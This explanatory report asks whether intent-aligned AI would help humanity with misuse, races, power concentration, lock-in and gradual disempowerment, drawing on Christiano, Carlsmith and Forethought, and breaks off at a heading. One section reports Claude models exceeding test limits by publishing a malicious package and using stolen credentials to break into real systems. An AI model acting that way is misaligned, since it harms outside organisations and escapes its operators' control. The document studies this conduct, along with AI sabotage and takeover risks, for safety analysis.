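# Whether intent-aligned AI would help humanity solve the remaining problems of the AI transition

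## What is intent-aligned AI, and what problems would it leave unsolved?

Intent-aligned AI is artificial intelligence that tries to do what its operator, a person or organisation, wants. Many AI safety researchers work on intent alignment because a very capable system that worked against its operators could take control away from people altogether. An intent-aligned AI can still fail at its task, or try to do something terrible because its operator wants it to.

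The AI transition is the period in which AI goes from assisting people to doing most of the world's cognitive work. Its remaining problems are the dangers and decisions that would persist even if every AI were intent-aligned. Some hope that aligned AI would help people solve these too, but critics reply that people need a fair amount of wisdom and coordination before they can use such help well. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) take the position that aligned superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans, could solve some of the other problems but not all. They reject a common view among those who expect superintelligence, which is that the outcome depends entirely on alignment: either humanity fails at it and permanently loses power, or it succeeds and then uses AI to solve all its other problems.

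### Christiano's definition

The definition of intent-aligned AI comes from Paul Christiano, who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he called an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do."

Christiano illustrated the idea with a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what H wants. The assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, know too little about the world to foresee a bad side effect, or know too little about H to realise that H would mind it. They can even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one, so one generation of aligned systems does not guarantee that the next will be aligned. None of these failures makes the assistant less aligned, because Christiano used "aligned" to describe motives, not knowledge or ability. Learning everything about H would make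 the assistant better at the job but not more aligned.

Christiano gives the example of an AI that goes out to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, when H really prefers oranges. He counts this as aligned behaviour because the AI is trying to do "what H wants" under that description (what philosophers call the *de dicto* reading), even though H does not want the particular thing it is trying to do, which is to buy apples (the *de re* reading). An aligned AI would also try to do what H wants when deciding how to clear up doubt about H's preferences. It would weigh how much the choice matters to H, how sure it already is and how annoying a question would be, and it could get that judgement wrong as well.

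Christiano's definition of alignment leaves out moral errors. An aligned AI can make them, and fixing them counts as alignment work only so far as it is part of getting the AI to try to do what its operator wants. He also separated getting an AI to try to do the right thing from "figuring out which thing is right". He granted that a broader definition would be defensible, but liked it less because it would bring in many subproblems that he thought were much less urgent and likely to need totally different techniques. It is easy to accept that the techniques would differ, since an engineer can work on a system's motives without a theory of ethics. His claim about urgency is harder to accept, because how long the other problems can wait depends partly on whether aligned AI would help with them.

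He also called his definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what it means for a machine to try. We can't infer a system's motives from its training objective alone. Evolution, for example, optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but people are not trying to maximise it. He found "what H wants" even more problematic, and the phrase is no easier to define when H is a company or a government whose members want different things.

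Christiano was using the term "intent alignment" by the time of his interview with Filan (2021). He guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation. He considered this one of the worst single problems he knew of, but still a minority of the ways humanity might fall short of its potential. He also said that some other risks arise early in the transition, before AI systems are competent enough to do much about them, "so a lot of the work falls to us".

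### How far today's systems fall short

This report assumes intent alignment for the sake of argument, but AI systems today are not intent-aligned. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario, a target machine and the task of retrieving a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

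The incidents also give some idea of what AI can do in late 2026. Models work as agents, carrying out long tasks without human intervention, and they often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The runs in these tests lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts to look for further cases.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The model needed an email account, and signing up for one required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. It found none and used a free disposable email service. It then opened an account at PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a real security vendor's database.

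This could be an honest mistake, like buying apples for someone who wanted oranges. Anthropic came close to treating it as one in July, when it reported that the models had apparently mistaken real targets for part of a simulation. The September assessment withdrew that explanation. Investigators re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to interpret them as coming from a real system.

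Anthropic called the faults biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, meaning that it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could do harm. Christiano's assistant can be wrong about the facts, but an assistant that was really trying to do what H wants would make some effort to check them. Claude Opus 4.7 failed in a plainer way, because it recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, and almost never questioned the assumption.

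The misbehaviour was narrow, in that Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. Newer models do better, though still not well. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is judging its own products here, and METR, an outside evaluator, has agreed to investigate independently. But Anthropic had reason to prefer the more favourable July account, which makes the harsher one more believable.

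### What would remain

Even if developers fix all of this, other problems could remain. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith defines solving alignment, roughly, as gaining safe access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI agents without losing control to them, and he says that this is very far from "enough on its own". People could have access to these benefits without using them. Carlsmith would still count the benefits as available if people could have cured cancer with such an AI but did not, or if a totalitarian regime used it mainly for bad ends. The benefit he most hopes for is help with the transition itself, but people would have to ask for that help and act on it.

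The seven remaining problems that matter most here are misuse, races, concentration of power, lock-in, damage to public reasoning, the moral status of AI systems, and a gradual loss of human influence.

Misuse is already happening. In November 2025, as Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune*, Anthropic said it had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack orchestrated mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm that include surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. A company can report only the misuse it catches, so these cases provide little evidence of how widespread the problem is. Intent alignment alone does not protect against misuse, because an AI that tries to do what its operator wants will also try to help an operator who wants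 to commit fraud.

Dangerous races can develop even if nobody is malicious and every AI involved faithfully serves its own side. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leading military power might feel pressure to strike before it loses the upper hand if it expects its rivals to acquire truly effective missile defences. Competition between AI developers also rewards those who take shortcuts on safety, and more conscientious developers then lower their own standards to keep up.

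Alignment may contribute to concentration of power. Even dictators need supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and those supporters can desert. A military and police force of drones and robots that always obeyed their operator would be safe for the operator but dangerous to everyone else, because it would remove this check.

Lock-in means a decision or distribution of power becomes practically impossible to reverse. It can come from good intentions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two countries that sign a treaty and bind their automated militaries to enforce it. The treaty could last indefinitely, even if both countries came to regret it.

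AI could damage public reasoning by giving anyone the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers, lobbyists and marketers to argue for a falsehood. People who know that AI can argue well for anything may also protect themselves by ignoring arguments, including sound ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve reasoning on the whole, so they see the task as limiting the harm and getting the benefits sooner.

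Alignment work could make the problem of AI systems' moral status worse. Nobody knows what makes a being conscious, and developers will probably build vast numbers of AIs before anyone finds out. If some of them have interests that matter morally, then training them to serve willingly, or to deny that they have interests, may wrong them. Carlsmith worries that his own work on alignment could contribute to this injustice. Giving AIs rights creates problems too. For example, if each running copy of an AI had one vote, most political power would go to whichever systems copied themselves fastest.

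The gradual loss of human influence is the hardest of the seven to picture, because nobody attacks or seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without people. Pay for labour has made up around 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending, which people mostly finance by working, makes up around 70 percent. Votes and boycotts give people some explicit control, but much of their influence comes from being needed. If AI does the work instead, people lose that influence. For example, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. This may happen even if each AI does what its operator asks, and the paper concludes that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not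 sufficient to prevent it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. The assumption matters because people who noticed they were losing influence might intervene. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would succeed, since the pressures behind this loss reinforce one another. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

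### Seeing, agreeing and acting

That disagreement is about civilizational competence, meaning a society's ability to see dangers, agree on a response and carry it out in time. A society can fail at any one of these separately, and the remaining problems differ in which ones they make difficult.

The main difficulty with gradual disempowerment is noticing it. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy grows quickly and people stay rich in absolute terms, so the usual indicators look healthy while people lose control. In a race, by contrast, everyone may see the danger clearly, but the racers lack an agreement that each can trust the others to keep.

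People can recognise a danger and have a remedy for it, but still fail to act in time. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the danger was hardly in dispute by the time the final trial results for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine were announced, but the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on authorising the vaccine almost a month later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one cause may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

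Anyone who claims that AI will help with a remaining problem therefore has to specify which part it would improve. An accurate AI forecast helps people see a crisis coming but may leave them just as divided about what to do. An AI mediator that helps two governments agree on a treaty does not give the inspectorate enough staff to enforce it. Failure in any one of the three parts can be enough to let a danger through, so a large improvement in one may be worth little while another stays weak.

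Speed makes all three harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that digital technology already develops faster than the rules and norms that govern it, and they doubt that institutions designed for slower change will be competent enough if AI speeds up research severalfold. They imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the administration had had to decide within twenty-four hours, it would have taken a quite different and far riskier course.

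## Why expect aligned AI to help with the rest?

People who expect aligned AI to help with the remaining problems start from the idea that AI would make dangers arrive faster but would also supply labour for dealing with them. A president with 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum, for example, might have AI advisers who could do days of staff work in that time. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, compared AI with cars in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026) about AI companies' safety plans. Cars made carjackings and drive-by shootings possible, but the police have cars too. She thinks the principle is sound but expects people to have much less time to apply it to AI.

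Put as an argument, the hope runs as follows:

1. The main thing missing for solving the remaining problems is good cognitive work, such as forecasting, research, negotiation and the design of institutions.
2. Intent-aligned AI will be able to do this work at least as well as people can, and far more of it.
3. It will be able to do so before any of the remaining problems causes irreversible harm.
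4. People with enough power to affect the outcome will put AI to this work and act on the results.
5. The help will outweigh the harm that equally capable AI does when it serves attackers, reckless competitors and people who want to seize power.

Conclusion: if AI is intent-aligned, humanity will probably solve the remaining problems with its help.

Premises 2 to 5 are empirical. They are predictions about what AI will be able to do, when, and how people will respond, so history, experiments and the record of AI in use can count for or against them. Premise 1 is only partly empirical. Evidence can show whether a shortage of research is what holds back pandemic defence, but whether any amount of research could settle what rights an AI should have depends on what kind of question that is, which is a philosophical matter.

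There are also reasons to doubt Premise 1. Carlsmith, who is hopeful about AI's help, points out that if the main obstacle to a global pause in AI development is political will, it isn't clear how much AI labour would help. Other obstacles are physical. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment take a long time to build, and that AI may become able to create the threats they are meant to protect against before it can help much with building them.

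### Early risks and later risks

Christiano's version of the hope depends on when a risk arises. In his interview with Filan, he expected changes that now take decades to take a couple of years, and later a couple of months. AI systems would do an enormous amount of thinking in that short time. If a nuclear war broke out during this period, people might feel that their AI had started it, while the AI systems would see it as one of many coordination problems that came up over what amounted to generations of change. Christiano thought one could call such a war an AI risk in the sense that nuclear war today is a risk of the industrial revolution. But he thought these later risks would be for "a civilization largely run by AI systems" to deal with, rather than for us.

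This explains who would work on the later risks but gives little reason to think they would succeed. In a nuclear crisis, intent-aligned systems would serve operators on opposite sides.

Christiano expected people to handle the early risks mostly without help from AI, including the ones that scared him most, which concern how humanity works out what it wants. AI will change how people talk and think about their values, and they could end up with values they would once have rejected. Nobody would be in a position to call this a mistake, because by then people would be happy with their new values.

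He said this in 2021, and AI has become far more competent since then, though unevenly. When Cotra spoke to 80,000 Hours in October 2025, AI was already speeding up her friends who do machine-learning research, but it was much worse at her own work, such as deciding on grants and thinking about unusual questions. She expected AI to do worse the further a task is from machine learning and software engineering, and named moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design as areas where it may not be good by default. One reason is that developers can train a model to code by checking whether the code runs, but they have no such quick test of whether it can carry out a one-year plan. If she is right, the "early" period may already be over for software security but continue for years for diplomacy.

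### Two feedback loops

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith considers the period before AI runs most things. He wants people to use AI, as it improves, to make the next systems safe. He focuses on loss of control over AI, which this report assumes away, but notes that his model also extends to other risks that grow as AI becomes more capable.

In the model, a developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and its safety range runs up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Three "security factors" determine whether this works. Safety progress extends the range. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back or change course when the next step would be unsafe. Carlsmith compares this to exploring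 a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely (safety progress) and a weak flashlight for spotting it (risk evaluation), and they need to be able to stand still until they have cleared the way (capability restraint).

AI can drive two feedback loops in this model. In the capabilities feedback loop, AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. In the safety feedback loop, AI that is safe to use strengthens the security factors, so people can safely use more capable AI, which can strengthen them further. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the capabilities loop or to restrain it. A developer that stops building more capable AI also stops getting better AI to use in the safety loop. But he thinks it would be worse if AI sped up capabilities research while safety research still depended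 on scarce human labour. Developers would then probably soon have systems they can't control, unless they held back for a long time.

AI could contribute to safety progress by doing alignment research. It already does some, such as grading other models' outputs during training and checking their written reasoning for signs of cheating. Carlsmith imagines AI eventually doing all of it, from proposing ideas to running experiments and interpreting results. AI could also make the world harder to attack, for example by proving mathematically that important software is secure, developing cheap diagnostic tests, or speeding up vaccine production. Carlsmith is writing about attacks by rogue AIs, but the same defences would work against people, so this part of his argument applies directly to misuse.

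To evaluate risks, AI could design and run tests for dangerous capabilities, help assess a developer's case that a system is safe, and make forecasts. Forecasting stands out because people can eventually compare the forecasts with what happened. Developers can use the results to train better forecasters, and users can check a system's record before trusting it.

AI's contribution to capability restraint is the hardest to predict. Better forecasts from AI might persuade a developer to be more careful. AI might also find deals that rivals would accept, or help design chips that report how people are using them. In the extreme case, militaries could use AI to enforce a limit on AI development, which Carlsmith considers one of the scariest applications.

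He adds a fourth, catch-all factor called "backdrop capacity", which covers how well a civilization is doing in general, including its wealth, health, institutions, wisdom and ability to work out what is true. He expects AI to improve it in many ways if there is time, and to damage it in others. He doubts that people focused on safety should work on it directly, because its effect on loss of control is so diffuse. That is reasonable for his purpose, but direct work on it looks like a higher priority for the remaining problems, because good institutions and sound public reasoning are among the main things people would need to deal with concentrated power or a gradual loss of influence.

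Carlsmith lists three fundamental objections to his own proposal: people may be unable to judge whether an AI's safety work is any good, a power-seeking AI may sabotage that work, and an AI capable enough to help may be capable enough to take over. Intent alignment largely removes the objections about sabotage and takeover. The first objection remains, since an AI can try hard to help and still produce bad research that nobody knows how to check. His practical worries also remain, namely that useful capabilities will arrive late and that too few people will invest in using them.

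John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the essay that the simple model follows one developer, while humanity's survival depends on what all of them do. He also asked who carries out the risk evaluation, how it reaches the people making decisions, and why they would act on it. Carlsmith replied that he had discussed multiple developers in an earlier essay, and that he had left out the decision-making process to avoid adding too much detail. But premise 4 depends mostly on how that process works.

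### Three clusters of tools

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt get closer to that detail in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the AI transition. They look for AI applications that someone should build to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's potential. They sort the most promising ones into three clusters.

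Epistemic tools, such as forecasting systems, fact-checkers and AI that helps with philosophical questions, help people see what is coming and what they could do about it. Coordination tools help groups reach and keep agreements. For example, an AI might negotiate on someone's behalf, or inspect a weapons site without revealing anything unrelated to the inspection. Risk-targeted tools deal with a specific danger, for example by automating alignment research, protecting AI models from theft or screening orders for synthetic DNA that could be used to make a pandemic virus. These three clusters closely match the three parts of civilizational competence, which are seeing, agreeing and acting.

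They acknowledge that coordination tools could do harm. A small clique could use them to gain power over everyone else. Tools for making binding promises can also be used to make binding threats, and could lead to a race to extort rivals or lock in choices before people are wise enough to make them well.

Companies will build many useful tools without encouragement, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt do not expect anyone to bring an important one forward by decades. Extra effort might speed up the most commercially attractive tools by only weeks or months, and those with weaker commercial incentives by many months or even years. They argue that small gains could still matter a great deal, because when AI is improving quickly, a few months can change which capability comes first.

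Suppose AI that can help design a pandemic virus will arrive in January, and effective screening of DNA orders in March. Bringing the screening forward by three months would put it in place before the danger. If the screening were two years behind, the same three months would help less, because they would shorten the dangerous period without ending it. So the argument is strongest where the two capabilities would otherwise arrive close together, and someone deciding what to accelerate needs a rough idea of both dates. The screening also has to be in use before the danger arrives, which takes longer than building it.

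Forethought describes four ways to accelerate a tool:

- **Data and tests.** Builders can collect examples for models to learn from, such as a record of mistakes people have made in important decisions. They can also create benchmarks, which give developers a target and allow automated training.
- **Work on top of existing models.** Scaffolding is software that helps a model do a particular task, for example by giving it tools or dividing the work into steps. The next generation of models may make it obsolete, but it can still be worth building if it helps during a critical period.
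- **Computing power.** As AI takes over more research, progress in each area will depend more and more on how much computing power it gets. Persuading a company or government to allocate some to protective research could therefore matter more than hiring people to do that research.
- **Barriers outside AI.** People may fail to use a tool because it is awkward, because they don't trust it or because it would expose private data. Better design, a good reputation or stronger privacy protection can fix this without any improvement in the underlying model.

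The general strategy is differential AI development, or deliberately bringing forward risk-reducing uses of AI relative to risk-creating ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the broader idea, differential technological development, in 2002. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) distinguishes work on applications from work on paradigms, meaning the basic ways of building AI. Work on paradigms might, for example, favour AI agents whose intermediate steps people can read over more opaque ones.

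Forethought thinks slowing down the dangerous uses is also worth doing, but less promising than speeding up useful tools. Slowing down a profitable technology usually requires broad agreement, because if one investor gives it up, another can take over, whereas anyone can speed up a useful tool on their own. But people who want to build dangerous tools can also act alone, and they often have more money behind them.

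Another worry is that work on protective tools might speed up AI in general. Forethought thinks this effect would be very small for something like a negotiation tool, but it could be significant for automated research, where progress in one field helps with others. A charity's investment might also be futile, because companies may respond by investing less themselves, or a new model may make it easy to do what took the charity a year. This risk is a reason to favour tools that the market neglects and work that AI can't quickly replace, such as experiments that depend on the pace of biology.

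Despite these worries, Forethought recommended in March 2025 that perhaps 30 percent of people working on existential risk focus on such applications right away, and thought the right share could later exceed half.

### Forethought's design sketches

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes these possible tools in more detail. One group, for public reasoning, includes software that flags persuasive but misleading sentences, traces a claim back to its source, or shows how reliable a speaker has been on the topic. Another group, called "angels-on-the-shoulder", helps individuals make decisions. For example, a "guardian angel" would run in the background and warn people before they did something they might regret. Other sketches cover facilitation for large groups, cheap and neutral arbitration, and monitoring systems that can confirm, without revealing someone's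 secrets, that they are keeping an agreement.

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes tools for "strategic awareness" that vary considerably in how hard they would be to build. The first would make getting answers about the future as easy as using a search engine. If someone asked how good British AI will be in two years, the system would turn this into several precise questions, look for similar past cases, estimate probabilities and explain how its answers might differ from what the user had in mind. AI already forecasts about as well as strong human forecasters, so a basic version is within reach. But some of the most important questions are about unprecedented events, for which past cases offer little guidance.

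A second tool would explore what might follow from a decision. AI would play the main actors, another AI would referee, and the system would run the scenario hundreds of times and look for turning points. Current models can do this too, but it is much harder to tell whether the results are good. A scenario set in 2030 can't be checked until then, and a bias in the referee would affect every run. The third tool would analyse public records to suggest why a company or government had acted as it did. It would be least reliable when the important information is secret, which is often when people need it most.

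Forethought expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users at first, because the tools may be expensive to run and take time to use well. An organisation may not use a tool that would benefit it unless someone inside is willing to stake their reputation on it. If spending more on computing power produces better foresight, the richest actors could use that foresight to outmanoeuvre everyone else, so the same tool could both support premise 2 and undermine premise 5.

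### A threshold of competence

*'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, an online essay, presents the most ambitious version of this hope. It argues that basically nobody wants the world to end, so if people destroy it anyway, it will be because they were not good enough at acting together, steering their institutions or working out what was true. There should then be some level of competence, perhaps a very high one, above which a society can largely eliminate the existential risks it creates, and AI could help society reach that level. On this view, raising society's competence might be an even higher priority than technical alignment, since a sufficiently competent society could delay building dangerous AI for as long as necessary.

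The starting observation doesn't fully support the essay's argument. It applies to accidents and races, which can end in disasters that none of the participants wanted. But some people do want to rule indefinitely, and better coordination could help them. The author recognizes this problem, noting in a footnote that the easy way to make a society coherent enough to survive is to put it under a dictator. Governments would need more power to prevent catastrophic misuse, and citizens would need more power over governments. The author also accepts that some disagreements are about values. For example, some people would knowingly take a considerable risk from misaligned AI to get medical advances in time to save their families.

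One commenter challenged the idea of a permanent threshold, arguing that improving a society's reasoning and coordination is an endless task because new problems keep appearing. The author agreed and described a more feasible goal, a tipping point after which society can keep solving problems as they come up. This is more plausible, but it gives up the most attractive part of the original claim, since a society that has to keep improving could also fall behind.

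### What each version needs

These versions of the hope need very different levels of AI capability. Christiano leaves later risks to systems that do most of the world's cognitive work. Carlsmith is most interested in a "sweet spot" where AI can greatly strengthen the security factors but can't yet disempower humanity. Forethought's sketches describe near-term systems. *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* suggests that models from 2025 might already be good enough for any use that requires everyone to have one, and that only a few specialised jobs, such as international coordination and the oversight of AI labs, might need something better.

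The problems also differ in who has to use the AI. A few leading developers could make a lot of progress on alignment research by themselves. Restraint also requires their competitors and governments to take part. Tools for public reasoning only work if many people rely on them, although according to the societal-uplift essay, much of the benefit would come from informing a few powerful decision-makers.

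Only Christiano's later risks come close to getting AI labour by default, because by then AI would be doing most of the work on everything. The other versions require deliberate effort. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that leading AI companies all plan to use AI to make later AI safe, but have not said how much of their AI labour they would devote to it. She gave the example of a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers that assigns only 100 of them to safety. That might be more than it had on safety before, but very few given how fast everything else was moving. *The first type of transformative AI?*, Forethought's 2025 article on the order of AI's effects, suggests influencing what AI changes first. People will be better prepared for a rapid, AI-driven acceleration in AI research if AI has already improved how they find information and make decisions. Otherwise, they will face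 it with roughly the institutions they have now.

Less capable AI is available sooner, but it leaves more for people to do, because someone still has to ask for the forecast, believe it and persuade others to act. That makes the near-term versions more vulnerable to the charge of circularity, which is that people must already be competent to benefit from help that is supposed to make them competent. More capable AI could do more of this work itself, but it would arrive later, when people might have less power to correct it if the results were not what they wanted.

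## Does the hope assume the competence it is meant to supply?

The circularity objection applies even when AI could provide help that almost everyone would want, such as preventing an engineered pandemic. An official has to ask the AI about weak points before anyone falls ill, and tell a good answer from one that only reads well. A minister has to trust the answer enough to spend money on it. Other governments then have to do the same, because a virus built with DNA from a careless supplier abroad will still cross the border. Only a society that was already fairly competent could do all this reliably, and critics doubt that any society is that competent.

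### Three versions of the objection

The logical version of the objection is that people need competence to get AI's help but can get that competence only from AI's help, so they can never start. The argument fails because societies already have some competence. The world eradicated smallpox without AI, for example. Using help can also take less skill than the help provides. A child needs to know only some words to learn others from a dictionary.

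The threshold version is that, even so, societies may not have enough competence to begin with. Below some level, people may ask AI for the wrong things and ignore its best answers, so they gain little and stay where they are. *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* lists as an advantage that much of the progress would be self-reinforcing, but also warns that adoption could be very difficult, especially for international coordination and democratic oversight. If progress depends on earlier progress, a society that starts too low may not get any. One commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* observed that optimists often ask whether people *could* solve alignment, while pessimists ask whether they *will*. Unlike the logical version, which is wrong about what people could do, the threshold version concerns what they will do, and only evidence can settle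 that.

In the ordering version, the plan needs its results before it can produce them. For example, Carlsmith describes a strategy of reaching a "sweet spot", where AI is very useful but can't yet disempower humanity, staying there as long as possible, and using the time to do a great deal of AI-assisted safety work. Staying there takes capability restraint, which is one of the things this work is supposed to strengthen. Rival developers would have to hold back before they had the AI-designed deals and inspections that might make holding back easier.

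As a partial answer, Carlsmith suggests that early efforts at restraint may make later ones easier, because people would have practised building coalitions and would have some of the infrastructure in place. He also thinks that anyone who plans to race to the brink and stop only at the last moment deserves scepticism.

### The same dispute in alignment research

*The Compendium* (Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, 2024) criticises the plan of using each generation of AI to help align the next. It calls this an "ordering error", arguing that people must achieve alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively. It also argues that supporters of the plan never explain how alignment gets solved, beyond saying that the AIs will help. People would also have to check the AIs' research, which *The Compendium* compares to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. Checking might be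 faster than doing the research, it argues, but would still take years.

People would have to check the research even if AI were intent-aligned. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert honestly explains that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Governments can make similar requests, such as asking for an arms treaty that binds their rival, leaves their own programme untouched and is attractive enough for the rival to sign.

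Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main obstacle when people outsource thinking they could not do themselves. An ignorant client is at least as likely to hire someone just as clueless, or someone happy to hide the problems, as to hire an expert. With AI, the equivalent mistake is to train or prompt the system to behave like the wrong kind of expert. The client may also not notice the mistake, and so be unable to learn by trial and error.

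A reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. If this were mostly false, the reviewer argued, marketplaces of ideas would not work at all, and someone who solved alignment could not convince most of the people who matter. But the reviewer also thought outsourcing would only work for a cautious developer, because a reckless one might consult its AI about alignment and then carry out the reckless plan the AI suggested.

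How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one depends on the subject. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) illustrates the worry that the difference might be small with a debate between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky over how suddenly AI would become powerful. In 2021, many people who followed the debate were unsure who was right. AI might likewise make reasonable points without anyone knowing whether they were correct. Many political disputes are more like that debate than like code that either runs or crashes.

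In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith proposes starting with research that people can check through experiments or formal proofs. AI could do a huge amount of this research, and the results could help people safely automate the rest. There is some evidence that the first step works. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods and data to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. But the team chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, so the experiment provides little evidence about research that is hard to check.

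One commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* thought alignment research might be at a lasting disadvantage to capabilities research. Developers can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by something like revenue, and can try again after a failure, but they have only fallible human judgement for assessing whether an AI is aligned.

Some of the work on the remaining problems, such as forecasts and security patches, is fairly easy to check, but no benchmark can show whether a new constitution will prevent a coup in thirty years. Even if people followed Carlsmith's proposal and started with forecasts and patches, a good record on those would give them less reason to trust AI on constitutions than on more work of the same kind.

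### From a good answer to a decision

Even if the answer is good and someone has checked it, Wentworth's question about Carlsmith's model still applies, because someone with power has to read the answer and have a reason to act on it. This might be easy in a small company, where the person who runs the tests may work down the hall from the person who decides on the release. The remaining problems usually involve more steps between the answer and the decision. For example, a university group might use AI to work out how police drones could make a coup easier. Its report would have to reach a parliamentary committee and then change the plans of a ministry that wants the drones. The minister may fully understand the report and still prefer a police force that always obeys.

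Uptake is the share of important decisions in which people seek, believe and act on the good advice available to them. To see how much uptake can matter, suppose a society must make ten decisions and get all of them right. On its own, it decides correctly half the time. AI advice is right 95 percent of the time, and the society follows it in a share *u* of its decisions. The chance of getting each decision right is then 0.95*u* + 0.5(1 − *u*), and the chance of getting all ten right is that number to the tenth power. The last column of the table gives the chance if the society could survive three mistakes.

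| Uptake | Advice is right | All ten right | At least seven right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.1% | 17% |
| 30% | 95% | 1% | 47% |
| 30% | 100% | 1.3% | 51% |
| 90% | 95% | 37% | 99% |

These numbers are made up to show how the parts interact. At 30 percent uptake, making the advice perfect barely changes the chance of getting all ten right, because most mistakes happen where nobody uses it. Raising uptake to 90 percent without improving the advice increases the chance from about 1 percent to about 37 percent. So a developer who wants to help with the remaining problems may do more good by getting people to use the AI than by making it more accurate.

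The pessimistic result depends heavily on the assumption that a single mistake is fatal. If the society can survive three mistakes, even 30 percent uptake raises its chance of survival from 17 percent to 47 percent. The illustration also assumes that people are equally likely to take advice on every decision. If they ignore it mainly on the decisions they would get wrong on their own, as the minister with the drones might, the true chances are lower than those in the table. The chances are higher if people ask for advice mainly on decisions beyond their competence.

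### When uptake feeds on itself

The table treats uptake as fixed, but people who see advice work may use it more. A second illustration lets uptake change in each period by

*k*·*u*²(1 − *u*) − 0.16*u*.

The first term is the gain in uptake. It includes (1 − *u*) because only decisions that people still make without advice can switch to being made with it. It includes *u*² on the assumption that people need to see several successes before they change their habits, so doubling uptake quadruples the rate at which the remaining decisions switch. The number *k* is larger when the advice is more visibly useful. The second term is the loss. Each period, 16 percent of existing uptake lapses as enthusiastic officials leave or a bad experience puts people off. These numbers are also invented.

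With *k* = 1, gains and losses balance at an uptake of 0.20 and again at 0.80. If uptake starts below 0.20, a society loses users faster than it gains them and uptake falls to zero, but if it starts above 0.20, it settles at 0.80. With *k* = 1.5, the threshold falls to about 0.12 and the upper level rises to about 0.88. A society that starts at 0.15 would therefore give up on AI advice with *k* = 1 but come to rely on it with *k* = 1.5.

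So the circle can be vicious or virtuous, depending on where a society starts and how obviously the advice helps. If *k* is below 0.64, losses exceed gains at any level of uptake, and even a society that took advice on nearly everything would gradually stop taking it.

The threshold exists only because of the squared term. If one success were enough to persuade people, the gain would be *k*·*u*(1 − *u*), and with *k* = 1 any uptake above zero would grow to 0.84. The threshold version of the objection therefore depends partly on whether people can judge advice for themselves or have to watch others use it first. For example, a programmer can test a security patch in an afternoon, but a diplomat can't find out alone whether an AI mediator works, because the other side has to accept it too.

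### Ways into the circle

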